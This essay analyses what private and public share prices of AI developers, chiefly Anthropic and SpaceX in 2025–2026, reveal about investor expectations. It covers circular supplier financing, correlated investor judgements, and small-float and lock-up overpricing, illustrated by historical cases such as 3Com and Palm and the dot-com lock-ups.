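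From March 2025 to May 2026, Anthropic's headline value rose about 16-fold while its revenue rose about 47-fold. Investors must have become much more optimistic about how large the company would eventually be, or more certain of it. But they were paying about a third as much for each dollar of revenue, so they probably expected a smaller percentage increase from then on. A company's price can rise sharply because the company has already grown, even if investors expect its growth to slow.

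### The 2023 inference from Anthropic's low price

In their 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used Anthropic's valuation as evidence against transformative AI. They argued that private valuations are more informative than public ones because people inside the AI industry know more than ordinary traders. Anthropic had reportedly just raised money at a headline valuation of about $4 billion.

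Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared this valuation with a rough estimate of what Anthropic would be worth if transformative AGI were coming. If the technology earned $100 trillion a year and Anthropic had a 10% chance of capturing 10% of that for ten years, its expected income would be $1 trillion a year, or $10 trillion in total. Anthropic's actual valuation was 2,500 times smaller. They concluded that Anthropic and its investors didn't collectively believe the company had a chance of inventing transformative AGI by 2043 and capturing its value. They called this "decent" but "imperfect" evidence that the technology would not arrive by then.

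The $10 trillion leaves out the cost of waiting, as they acknowledge. It also leaves out *dilution*, which is when existing owners' percentage stakes shrink because a company issues new shares. By May 2026, a stake in Anthropic bought in early 2023 had shrunk to about a quarter of its original percentage.

We can include both by treating the $10 trillion as ten yearly payments that begin a year after transformative AGI arrives, with a quarter of the money going to 2023 investors. The table shows the chance of arrival that would have made $4 billion a fair price, assuming Anthropic would be worthless without transformative AGI.

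| Year of arrival | At a 10% discount rate | At a 25% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 0.7% | 4% |
| 2043 | 1.8% | 39% |

Investors in young companies often demand returns of 25% or more, partly because many such companies fail. The 10% chance of success already allows for some of that risk, so the implied probability of transformative AGI by 2043 is probably between 1.8% and 39%. It would be lower if investors also expected Anthropic to earn money from ordinary products. The low price was therefore fairly good evidence that investors did not confidently expect transformative AGI by 2033 with Anthropic among the winners, but much weaker evidence about 2043.

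A buyer may also pay far less than they think a company is worth. Forge Global lists Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded work on the risk of human extinction from AI, as an investor in Anthropic's 2021 and 2023 rounds. Even if he thought Anthropic might be worth trillions, he had no reason to offer more than the price it would accept.

Anthropic's share price rose 52-fold between early 2023 and May 2026. This weakens the case for treating the 2023 price as a reliable judgment by well-informed people, but it doesn't prove they were wrong, because they may have thought such a rise was possible but unlikely.

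The rise also doesn't refute the forecast for 2043. A $965 billion valuation is less than a tenth of the $10 trillion benchmark, and an ordinary but very successful product could justify it. Still, anyone who counted the low price as evidence against transformative AGI should count the higher price as at least weak evidence for it.

### One cycle of circular financing

Private prices are harder to interpret when the investor is also a supplier. In *circular financing*, a supplier funds the customer that buys its products. Suppose a chipmaker already owns shares in an AI developer, and the last funding round put the developer's headline value at $100 billion and the chipmaker's shares at $5 billion.

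1. The chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares, at a price that gives the developer a headline value of $200 billion.
2. The developer spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips.
3. The chips cost $4 billion to make, so the chipmaker reports a profit of $6 billion.
4. The developer's share price has risen by 90%, because the company was worth $190 billion before the new money. The chipmaker therefore reports another $4.5 billion gain on its old shares.

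The developer's headline value has doubled, and the chipmaker has reported profits of $10.5 billion. But the chipmaker has $4 billion less cash than when it started, and no outside customer has paid for anything. If its shareholders expect the $6 billion in profit to recur every year and pay 25 times profit, its market value rises by $150 billion.

An analyst might count a chip supplier's investment in an AI developer, the developer's chip purchases and its higher valuation as three separate signs of demand for AI, although they all come from one decision. The developer does receive the chips, however, and may use them to serve paying customers. Whether the arrangement makes sense depends on how much money eventually comes in from outside the two companies.

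According to press reports cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, about 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank. Much more money went the other way, with about half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs going to Microsoft.

### Anthropic's suppliers as shareholders

**Amazon** has put $18 billion into Anthropic, by AllMind's count. Fortune (2026) reports estimates that Amazon owned a mid-to-high-teens percentage of the company, worth roughly $135 billion to $160 billion at the May valuation. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, but Anthropic can draw on it only as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

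Amazon reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, and marked up its Anthropic shares by a further $50.5 billion in the second. Together, these gains are nearly four times what it had invested in the company. They are based on prices set in private funding rounds, including the May round, in which Amazon itself invested $5 billion. Citing Amazon's higher profits as separate evidence of AI growth therefore counts Anthropic's share price twice.

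The same price rise can appear as a *loss* in Anthropic's accounts. When investors hold loans that convert into shares, a higher share price increases what the company owes them. This may explain much of Anthropic's $80.75 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, which was about five times its revenue.

Google supplies Anthropic with cloud services and chips, competes with it in AI models, and owns a large stake. According to Forge Global, Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought about $1.05 billion of Anthropic shares at $3.00 each in October 2023. At the offer price of $83, those shares alone would be worth about $29 billion.

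In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. At the same time, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Nvidia To Invest Up To $15 Billion In Anthropic*.

**The private placement.** When Anthropic listed, seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares directly from it. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* gives the amounts:

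| Investor | Amount | Main connection with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Cloud services and chips |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | Chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Chips |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Helps design Google's chips and supplies leased hardware |
| Micron | $1 billion | Makes memory chips |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Cloud services, and sells access to Claude |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Manufactures chips |

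The seven agreed to pay whatever price Anthropic set for the public offering, but their commitments could still affect that price. They had promised fixed sums, so a higher price would get them fewer shares without reducing what they spent. Their purchases made up about 24% of the more than $107 billion raised, and an early promise from well-known companies can encourage others to buy. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round* quotes a prospectus passage showing that Google's $10 billion was partly an older obligation, so it is weaker evidence of what Google thought Anthropic was worth in November.

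The $26 billion would cover about 37% of what Anthropic owes for computing and infrastructure in the year after September 2026, but only about 3% of its total commitments. Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year is a much larger source of money. Its suppliers can help it expand sooner, but customers will have to pay for most of the expansion.

Before the $63 billion chip-leasing deal, Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion that a financing company borrowed to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The lenders were relying mainly on Broadcom for repayment, so a low interest rate on this debt would be poor evidence that they trusted Anthropic's growth forecasts.

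### How much a supplier's investment shows

It is reasonable to take suppliers' investments seriously, because suppliers may be better informed than a fund manager who sees only the accounts. Cloud companies can see how much computing Anthropic uses, and chipmakers know what its competitors are ordering. Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers. Carmakers, for example, lend money to people who buy their cars, and people don't take this as a sign that demand for cars isn't real.

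The analyst Dan Ives thinks the identity of Anthropic's seven investors may matter more than the $26 billion, because the companies that make its chips, host its models and distribute its products will all have a stake in it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of the earlier deal that Microsoft and Anthropic would increasingly be customers of each other. This is normal in business, but it gives Microsoft reasons to invest besides expecting the shares to rise.

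The chipmaker in the earlier example can break even on a poor investment. It paid $10 billion for shares and made $6 billion on the resulting chip sales, so it loses money only if the shares turn out to be worth less than $4 billion. In general, a supplier that invests I and gets all of it back in sales at a profit margin m breaks even when the shares are worth

I × (1 − m)

A supplier's purchase of shares in an AI company is weaker evidence of optimism than an outside investor's purchase at the same price. An outside investor who pays $10 billion needs the shares to be worth $10 billion to break even, but a supplier may recover part of that amount through profit on its sales to the company.

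But the formula assumes that the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. If other customers were waiting for them, the supplier would have made the $6 billion anyway, so the shares alone have to be worth the whole investment. Computing capacity was scarce in 2026, which makes it less likely that Nvidia needed to pay Anthropic to buy Nvidia chips. Nvidia might still have wanted to secure orders for when chips are easier to get, especially as Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD.

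### How many independent opinions remain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe a president who asks ten advisers whether a military raid will succeed. They all put the chance at 70%. If the advisers are clones with the same information, the president learns no more from all ten than from one. If each has different evidence, the president can be much more than 70% confident.

Most groups of investors are somewhere in between. Suppose the estimates of n investors have errors of the same typical size, with variance s², and the correlation between any two errors is c. The variance of their average error is

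s² × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

The average of k independent estimates would have an error variance of s²/k. Setting the two equal shows how many independent opinions the group is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

If c = 0.6, the seven companies in the private placement count as 7/4.6, or about 1.5, independent investors. Adding more investors of the same kind would barely raise k, which can never exceed 1/c, or 1.67 here. If c = 0.2, the seven would count as about 3.2.

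Nobody has measured c for these companies, but there are good reasons to think it is well above zero. They all profit from spending on AI and can see one another's investments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats heavy AI spending by large technology companies as a "market weight signal" about when AGI will arrive. It also warns that a company might spend heavily because it fears falling behind a competitor, without independently concluding that transformative AI is close. That fear could push several companies' investments in the same direction.

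The correlation greatly changes what an observer should conclude. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that Anthropic will grow very fast, and each independent company's decision to invest doubles the observer's odds. Seven independent decisions would multiply the odds by 2⁷, or 128, and raise the chance to 97%. If the seven count as only about 1.5 independent decisions, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.9, and the chance rises to about 42%.

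## Small floats: models and evidence from earlier listings

When a company first lists, its *float*, the shares that investors can currently trade, is often only a small part of the company. Most of the rest usually belongs to founders, staff and early investors who have signed a *lock-up*, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the listing. When internet companies listed in the late 1990s, lock-ups typically covered about 80% of their shares for at least six months, according to *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006).

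Suppose a company has a billion shares, sells 50 million of them at $100 and locks up the rest. Its market value is $100 billion, but the buyers have paid only $5 billion. The $100 billion is a good measure of what investors in general think only if those buyers have typical opinions.

### Betting against a share

Investors can short shares, as they can bonds, by borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. Someone who shorts a share at $100 makes $30, minus a fee for the loan, if the price falls to $70. If the price rises to $200, they lose $100, and the potential loss has no limit.

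Short selling is often hard, as Lamont and Thaler explain in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003). Shares have no central lending market, so a short seller has to find an owner willing to lend, usually an institution such as a mutual fund. That is difficult if individuals own most of the shares, and especially difficult just after a listing. The lender can also ask for the shares back at any time, which may force the short seller to buy when the price is high.

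### When only optimists can trade

In 1977, the economist Edward Miller argued that if investors disagree about what a share is worth and pessimists can't sell it short, the most optimistic investors set its price. Pessimists can only refuse to buy, which doesn't affect the price if there are enough optimists to buy every share on offer.

For example, 1,000 investors have valuations spread evenly between $50 and $150, so ten of them fall within each dollar. Each may buy one share, and nobody can sell short. If S shares are for sale, the S most optimistic investors buy them, and the price is the valuation of the last one:

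price = $150 − S/10

The price is $145 with 50 shares for sale, $100 with 500, and $60 with 900, although the average opinion of a share's value is $100 in all three cases. An analyst who took the $145 price as the average opinion would overstate it by 45%. If Anthropic's offer price were too high by the same proportion, the growth needed to justify the company's value in the five-year example would fall from 44% a year to 34%.

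Disagreement raises the price further when the float is small. If valuations instead run from $0 to $200, the average is still $100, but 50 shares sell for $190. Lamont and Thaler note that Miller expected the effect to be largest for newly listed companies with short histories and exciting products, which is a fair description of most AI developers.

Short selling weakens the effect because whoever buys a borrowed share owns it, so each short sale adds to the number of shares that investors can hold. With 50 original shares and the first set of valuations, the price falls from $145 to $97.50 if everyone who values the share below its price can short one. If only a fifth of those investors can find a share to borrow, the price falls to $129.

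Miller's argument also assumes that optimists ignore the views of pessimists who can't trade. Lamont and Thaler describe a 1987 model by Diamond and Verrecchia in which investors know that some pessimists can't trade and lower their valuations to allow for it. Restrictions on short selling then hide information but don't make shares too expensive on average. Overpricing therefore requires some investors who don't make this correction.

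### Paying extra for the chance to resell

In Miller's example, the price matches at least one investor's valuation. Harrison and Kreps showed in 1978 that the price can exceed every investor's valuation, because investors will pay extra for the chance to sell later to someone more optimistic.

Suppose two groups of investors both value a share at $100 today. News next month will move each group's valuation to either $120 or $80, with equal probability and independently of the other group. Either group can afford all the shares, so next month's price will be the higher of the two valuations. There is a three-quarters chance that this is $120 and a one-quarter chance that it is $80, which gives an average of $110. Both groups will therefore pay $110 for the share now, even though each values it at $100.

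This works only if the groups keep disagreeing and sometimes swap places. Scheinkman and Xiong attributed the disagreement to overconfidence. In their 2003 model, each group trusts a different source of news too much, so the same announcements push their opinions apart.

### How the size of the float matters

In both of these resale models, investors don't mind risk, so one group will happily hold every share and the size of the float makes no difference. Hong and colleagues add investors who want a discount for holding a lot of one risky share. The more shares there are, the more each group would like the other to hold some of them. One group buys the whole float only if its valuation exceeds the other's by more than

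K = Q/(ητ)

Here Q is the float, η (eta) is how much risk each group is willing to bear, and τ (tau) is how precise the groups think their forecasts are. The option to resell pays off only when d, the gap between the two valuations, is larger than K. If the groups start with the same opinion, the option adds the average value of max(d − K, 0) to the price.

Suppose d follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of $20. If K is $10, the chance to resell is worth about $4. Doubling the float raises K to $20 and reduces the value of that chance to $1.70. Quadrupling the original float raises K to $40 and reduces the value to 17 cents.

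The end of a lock-up can multiply the float in this way overnight. Hong and colleagues calculate how far the price would fall if speculation accounted for 80% of it beforehand. The size of the fall depends on how much of that 80% comes from Miller's effect and how much from the chance to resell.

| Float after the lock-up ends | All Miller's effect | Half and half | All resale |
|---|---|---|---|
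| Twice as large | −7% | −15% | −23% |
| Three times | −15% | −51% | −65% |
| Four times | −22% | −76% | −79% |

These figures show what the model can produce, not that speculation made up 80% of real prices. The model also predicts that trading and volatility decline as the float grows. If the float quadruples and the split is even, the share of the float that changes hands falls by 55% and volatility falls by 14%. Hong and colleagues prefer the even split because trading fell a lot after the internet crash, while volatility fell only modestly.

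Prices also tend to fall on the day a lock-up ends, which is harder to explain because everyone knows the date in advance. In the model, each group of outside investors believes that the company's insiders share its view. The insiders are more realistic than the optimists who hold the shares, so they sell more than those optimists expected and the price falls. The model implies that this happens after 50% to 75% of listings. In earlier studies, about 60% of newly listed shares did worse than expected on the day the lock-up ended.

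The same mistaken belief raises the share price before the lock-up ends. Each group thinks the insiders will eventually take on some of the other group's risk, so it expects the other group to bid more aggressively and places more value on the chance to resell to that group.

### Why informed traders may not correct a price

A professional trader who sees that a share is overpriced may still not bet against it. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that the traders best able to spot mispricing mostly manage other people's money, and that their clients judge them by recent results.

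For example, a fund with $100 million of clients' money shorts a million shares at $100 because it thinks they are worth $50. It is right, but the price rises to $160 before it falls. At $160, the fund has lost $60 million. Some clients withdraw their money because they can't tell whether the fund was unlucky or wrong, and the owners of the borrowed shares demand more collateral. The fund has to buy the shares back at $160, which pushes the price higher. It loses $60 million instead of making $50 million.

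Fund managers know this can happen, so they make smaller bets, particularly against shares that swing a lot. Ofek and Richardson (2003) found in *DotCom Mania* that internet shares had a typical daily variation of 7.4% between 1998 and early 2000, compared with 3.5% for other shares. Informed traders may therefore avoid the shares most likely to be badly mispriced.

### 3Com and Palm

This is hard to test because nobody knows the right price of a share. Lamont and Thaler got around the problem by studying cases in which investors could buy the same shares in two ways, at different prices.

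On 2 March 2000, the network equipment company 3Com sold the public about 5% of Palm, its subsidiary that made hand-held computers. It planned to give the other 95% to 3Com shareholders before the end of the year. They would receive about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they owned, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share. Each 3Com share also included a claim to 3Com's profitable other businesses and to more than $10 in cash and securities.

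Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145, but it closed at $81.81. Investors valued the rest of 3Com at minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total. Major newspapers pointed this out the next day, but the gap took about two months to close.

At 3Com's share price, a Palm share could be worth at most $54, even if the rest of 3Com was worth nothing. People who bought Palm directly paid at least 77% more than that. The price they paid valued the whole company at roughly $50 billion, although their own shares were worth about $2.5 billion at most. An analyst who calculated Palm's implied growth from the $50 billion valuation would have measured the expectations of a small group of buyers, while many other investors could get the same shares for much less by buying 3Com.

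In theory, a trader could have bought 3Com, shorted Palm and waited for the gap to close. But the brokerage firms and institutions that controlled much of Palm's float had generally agreed not to lend their shares immediately. As more shares became available to borrow, short selling rose from 19% of the float in the first month to a peak of 148%. (It can exceed 100% because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it again.) The gap narrowed as short sales grew, which is what we would expect if a small supply of shares had caused the overpricing.

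Prices of *options*, contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, also suggested that Palm was overpriced. On 17 March, a trader could combine options and borrowing into a bet against Palm equivalent to selling it at about $39, while the shares traded at $55. A gap that large makes sense only if shorting Palm directly was extremely expensive or practically impossible.

The fees short sellers pay to borrow shares could justify Palm's price. *Securities Lending, Shorting, and Pricing* (Duffie, Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2001) shows that when lendable shares are hard to find, a share's price can start above even the most optimistic buyer's valuation, then gradually fall. On this account, Palm's owners were sensibly paying for the income they could earn by lending their shares. Lamont and Thaler reply that somebody always has to own the shares without lending them out, and those owners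 could have made the same investment for less through 3Com or options. The lending fees others reported for Palm, at most 35% a year, were also too low to explain the gap.

Lamont and Thaler looked for every company that had sold less than 20% of a subsidiary to the public between 1996 and 2000 and planned to give away the rest soon afterwards, and found 18. In six cases, including Palm's, the parent was clearly worth less than its holding in the subsidiary. These parents' shares outperformed the subsidiaries' by an average of 30 percentage points from the first day this happened until just after the parent announced the date of the giveaway.

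### Internet shares and the end of lock-ups

Lock-ups provide a larger test because hundreds of companies release shares on different dates. Ofek and Richardson studied 305 internet companies that listed between January 1998 and April 2000 and compared each company's share price with an index of internet shares.

The average share fell 5.3% relative to the index in the ten days up to the end of a lock-up, and another 3.3% over the next ten days. Trading volume roughly doubled around that date. The average number of insiders selling shares rose from 0.8 per company in the month before to 4.0 in the month after, and was still 3.6 six months later. Insiders sold gradually, so the effect on prices may have been gradual too.

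Ofek and Richardson also compare the six months before each lock-up ended with the six months after. For the period before the internet crash of March 2000, they estimate a total effect of −35%. About 26 points of this reflect the end of unusually good performance. The shares beat the index by 0.23% a day before the lock-up ended and roughly matched it afterwards. Only the 8.6% fall around the date itself is a decline relative to other internet shares.

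However, the method could miss part of the effect. An unusually large number of lock-ups ended in the spring and second half of 2000, and by the end of the year internet shares had fallen nearly 70% from their peak. If the new shares pushed down prices across the whole sector, the index would have fallen too, and comparing each share with the index would understate the effect. But many other things changed in 2000, and we can't tell from one crash how much of the fall came from the extra shares. Hong and colleagues acknowledge two other common explanations, that short selling became easier and that investors learned the companies were worth less than they had thought.

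### Listed funds that hold private AI shares

Before SpaceX and Anthropic listed, small investors could buy into them indirectly through listed funds. These funds publish a *net asset value*, an estimate of what their holdings are worth per share, which we can compare with the share price. They are *closed-end* funds, which means they have a fixed number of shares and don't have to buy them back at net asset value. Webull noted that nothing automatically returns the share price of one such fund, Destiny Tech100, to its net asset value.

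The Fundrise Innovation Fund, which held shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, listed in New York on 19 March 2026. It had about $650 million of assets and more than 100,000 investors, according to Renaissance Capital. Most of those investors could not sell at first because shares bought before 20 February were locked up for 180 days, according to Fundrise.

The Fundrise VCX fund's net asset value before the listing was $18.97 a share. Within a week, the price peaked at $575, according to Ji's *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides*. The next day, the short seller Citron Research announced that it was betting against the fund, and the shares fell 31% to close at $262, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fund With Stakes in Anthropic, SpaceX Plunges After Short Report* (2026).

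| Fund | Date | Price as a multiple of net asset value |
|---|---|---|
| Fundrise Innovation Fund | 25 March 2026, peak | 30 |
| Fundrise Innovation Fund | 26 March 2026, close | 14 |
| Destiny Tech100 | Early February 2026 | about 3 |
| Destiny Tech100 | Around SpaceX's listing | about 2 |

The February figure comes from *Another Destiny?* (stwsactionthisday, 2026), by a newsletter writer who had sold and then shorted Destiny Tech100. The writer says the multiple was about 11 when they first disclosed the bet.

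A fund's net asset value is an imperfect benchmark because it can be out of date. Destiny Tech100 (2026) reported that its net asset value rose from $6.44 to $19.97 a share during 2025, so a buyer who expected further growth could reasonably have paid more than the latest figure. Anthropic's share price rose about 3.2-fold from its February funding round to its listing in November. For a fund that held only Anthropic, a price of three times net asset value in February would have been a good forecast of its net asset value in November.

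If buyers had believed that the Fundrise fund's holdings were worth 30 times their stated value, they would have valued Anthropic at about $11.5 trillion, compared with the $380 billion investors had agreed in February. It is much more likely that many people wanted AI shares and very few of the fund's shares were for sale. A measure of expected AI growth based on the fund's price would have fallen by almost a third on the day one short seller announced its bet.

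The fund also shows how dangerous it can be to bet against an overpriced share. It closed its first day at about $76, already four times its net asset value. Someone who shorted it at that price would have lost about $500 a share four trading days later, more than six times the sale price. Unlike 3Com's shareholders, they also had no date by which they could expect the two values to converge.

AI developers don't publish a net asset value, so it is harder to tell whether a small float affects their share prices. Zhipu AI and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in 2026 with small floats, and the model by Hong and colleagues predicts larger price swings when the float is small. The sharp falls in both companies' shares around the release of Kimi K3 may therefore exaggerate how much investors in general lowered their expectations.

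### When small floats do not overprice

In 12 of Lamont and Thaler's 18 cases, the parent was not clearly worth less than its holding in the subsidiary, although less than a fifth of each subsidiary was for sale. The 12 subsidiaries included large, familiar businesses such as Lucent and Delphi. They may still have been overpriced, because the test detects only extreme overpricing. But the subsidiaries in the other six cases were all technology companies, so a small float probably needs to coincide with unusual enthusiasm to cause overpricing that extreme.

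Lock-ups show a similar pattern. Over the last two days of a lock-up, internet shares fell 2.0% relative to the index, while studies of other companies found falls of 1.1% to 1.2%. After the crash of March 2000, internet shares did no worse in the six months after a lock-up than in the six months before. Ofek and Richardson suggest that by then the optimists had changed their minds or left.

A larger float can even raise a price, because investors will pay more for a share they can easily resell. Hong and colleagues describe a study of several dozen Chinese companies that issued two kinds of shares with identical rights, A shares for Chinese investors and B shares for foreigners. Between 1994 and 2000, A shares cost on average 400% more than B shares and traded five times as often. A larger float was associated with lower prices for A shares, as the disagreement models predict, but with higher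 prices for the less traded B shares.

There is also experimental evidence against Miller. In an experiment reported in 2013, Kaplan and colleagues randomly increased the supply of lendable shares in companies that were expensive to short. If a shortage of shares to borrow had been keeping their share prices too high, the extra supply should have lowered them, but Kaplan and colleagues found no sign that it did.

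Finally, investors know when a lock-up will end, so they may have allowed for it. In the example with 1,000 investors, suppose everyone knows that the float will grow from 50 shares to 500 in six months and that the price will then be $100. Even someone who values the share at $150 should wait and buy it for $100 instead of paying $145 now. If enough people wait, the price never gets close to $145. It can stay high only if some buyers are impatient, expect good news before the lock-up ends, or underestimate how much insiders will sell.

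The price fall at the end of a lock-up therefore measures only the selling that investors did not expect. If the price holds steady that day, it may have been reasonable all along, or it may have already fallen in the preceding weeks as investors prepared for the new shares.

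## The SpaceX and Anthropic listings of 2026

SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, and each sold less than a tenth of its shares to the public. Both share prices have since swung far more than a reasonable change in AI forecasts would seem to justify. Existing holders may sell more shares on dates already known, so observers have some chance of learning how much of each price comes from scarcity.

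### SpaceX

SpaceX sold its shares at $135 and raised $75 billion, or about $86 billion with the extra shares its banks had the right to sell. At that price the company was worth $1.77 trillion, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO*, so the public bought about 4% of it, or 5% with the extra shares.

SpaceX shares began trading at $150 on 12 June. They closed that day at $160.95 and reached $225.64 within days, but later fell as low as $104.83, according to finanzen.at's *If You'd Invested $10,000 in SpaceX at Its IPO* (2026). They traded at about $145 in late October, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026), and were back near the offer price by the time Anthropic listed on 19 November. On 2 December they closed at $139.87, according to AktienCheck's *SpaceX Aktie* (2026).

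SpaceX's share price doesn't only reflect expectations about AI, because the company also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Its AI unit, which rents out computing capacity, brought in $7.6 billion of the company's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, according to AktienCheck's *SpaceX Aktie fällt unter den Ausgabepreis* (2026). The unit's revenue had risen 830% in a year. The published growth rates imply that the rest of the company grew by about 47%, so investors also had good reasons unrelated to AI to buy the shares.

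Suppose AI accounts for half of SpaceX's value and the shares fall 10%. Investors may have cut their valuation of the AI business by 20%, or they may equally have cut their valuation of the rockets and satellites by 20% without changing their minds about AI.

SpaceX's AI revenue also depends heavily on Anthropic. If Anthropic paid the $1.25 billion a month in its original contract throughout the third quarter, it provided about half of the AI unit's revenue. A rise in SpaceX's share price may therefore partly reflect investors' expectations for Anthropic, and an analyst who treats the two share prices as separate signs of AI demand counts some of the same spending twice.

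On 4 December, SpaceX's shares fell about 5%, to around $131.55 in late trading. finanzen.at's *Why SpaceX Stock Is Down Today* (2026) attributes the drop to a general fall in AI shares and to a statement by Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs, that it had not yet agreed to merge with SpaceX. A lock-up on up to 798 million SpaceX shares was also due to end four days later, and some holders may have sold before those shares could reach the market. Only the general fall in AI shares has much to do with expected AI growth, and nobody can tell from the price how much of the 5% it explains.

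### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic's business is almost entirely AI, so its share price avoids most of these problems. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Its founders sold about 24 million of these, and the company sold the rest. Its banks then used their right to buy another 147 million, bringing the total to 1.127 billion when the sale closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). That was 8.4% of the shares outstanding, up from about 7% before the extra allotment. Including the $26 billion that technology companies invested directly, the listing raised $119.5 billion, about $2 billion of which went to the founders.

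Anthropic and its banks chose the $83 price, and investors wanted many more shares at that price than were for sale. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts orders at about six times the supply. True demand was probably lower, because investors often order more shares than they want when they expect to get only some of them. Still, investors who got fewer shares than they wanted had to buy the rest from other investors once trading began.

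The first trade was at $111.50, and the price peaked at $115.10 that day. On 24 November, four trading days after the $83 sale, the shares closed below the offer price. They traded as low as $73.85 the next day, then rose in every session through 4 December, when they closed at a record $126.00.

### Why reported values differ

During these weeks, news reports valued Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. They used different prices and counted different shares. Freedom Bunker starts from 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering. The fully diluted count adds:

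- 1.77 billion shares that staff can buy under options, at an average price of $2.91
- 1.07 billion shares promised to staff who have not yet earned them
- 2.05 billion shares reserved for future grants to staff

This gives 18.1 billion shares in all. (The banks' extra allotment adds about 1% to either count.)

| Price | Value of outstanding shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00, the offer price | $1.10 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
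| $111.50, the first trade | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| $97.17, the first day's close | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $126.00, the close on 4 December | $1.66 trillion | $2.28 trillion |

The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* reports a value that matches the fully diluted share count multiplied by the opening price. By the end of the day, the share price had fallen well below $111.50.

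Mixing the two share counts can hide a large price change. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026) values Anthropic at $1.62 trillion on 3 December, using outstanding shares. Comparing this with the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price, which uses the other count, suggests a gain of 8%, but each share had gained 46%.

The fully diluted count is better for calculating implied growth, because staff will own part of the future profits. However, it includes shares reserved for future grants, which would cover roughly four years of new staff shares at 3% a year. An analyst who starts from $1.5 trillion and also allows for 3% yearly dilution counts many of those shares twice.

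### What the price swings imply about growth

In the earlier five-year calculation, the offer price required Anthropic's revenue to grow by 44% a year. That assumed a 12% return, a 25% profit margin and a sale at 25 times profit. If those assumptions stay the same, the growth required at any other price is given by

1 + growth = 1.44 × (price / $83)^(1/5)

Because the extra growth compounds over five years, a price that is 10% higher adds only about three percentage points a year.

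| 2026 | Price | Revenue needed in five years | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | $423 billion | 44% |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $568 billion | 53% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $495 billion | 49% |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $450 billion | 46% |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $376 billion | 41% |
| 25 November, close | $82.79 | $422 billion | 44% |
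| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $542 billion | 51% |
| 2 December, close | $111.78 | $570 billion | 53% |
| 4 December, close | $126.00 | $642 billion | 57% |

The 35% rise between the closes of 25 November and 2 December raised required growth from 44% to 53% a year. By 4 December the rise had reached 52% and required growth was 57%. Taken literally, these figures mean that investors added $220 billion to their forecast of Anthropic's yearly revenue in six trading days.

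SpaceX's swings were even larger. Under the same assumptions, and starting from its third-quarter revenue, its highest price requires revenue growth of 70% a year and its lowest requires 46%. These rates cover its rocket and satellite businesses as well as AI.

Investors may have changed one of the other assumptions instead. Someone who paid $126 for an Anthropic share and still expected revenue of $423 billion would earn about 3% a year rather than 12%. To earn 12%, they would need the next buyer to pay 38 times profit, or Anthropic to keep 38% of its revenue as profit.

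Investors may also have changed their minds only about an unlikely outcome. In the earlier example, they saw a 10% chance that Anthropic was worth $10 trillion and otherwise valued it at $0.5 trillion. Raising that chance to 18% would increase the price by 52%, even though they would still think $0.5 trillion was the most likely value.

The rise was not a response to new financial results. Anthropic had published its third-quarter results before the offering and had not yet reported any quarterly results as a listed company.

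### Other reasons for the swings

The fall in technology shares explains some of Anthropic's poor first week. On 20 November, Nvidia lost 14% and Anthropic 9%. By then, Nvidia had fallen 47.5% since 6 October and the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

The market's recovery explains much less of Anthropic's subsequent rise. Its shares rose 31.7% between the closes of 27 November and 3 December, while the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, rose 3.3% (finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Surged This Week* (2026)). Anthropic has not traded long enough for a reliable estimate of its β, but even if its shares normally moved twice as much as the index, the market would account for under 7 percentage points of the rise.

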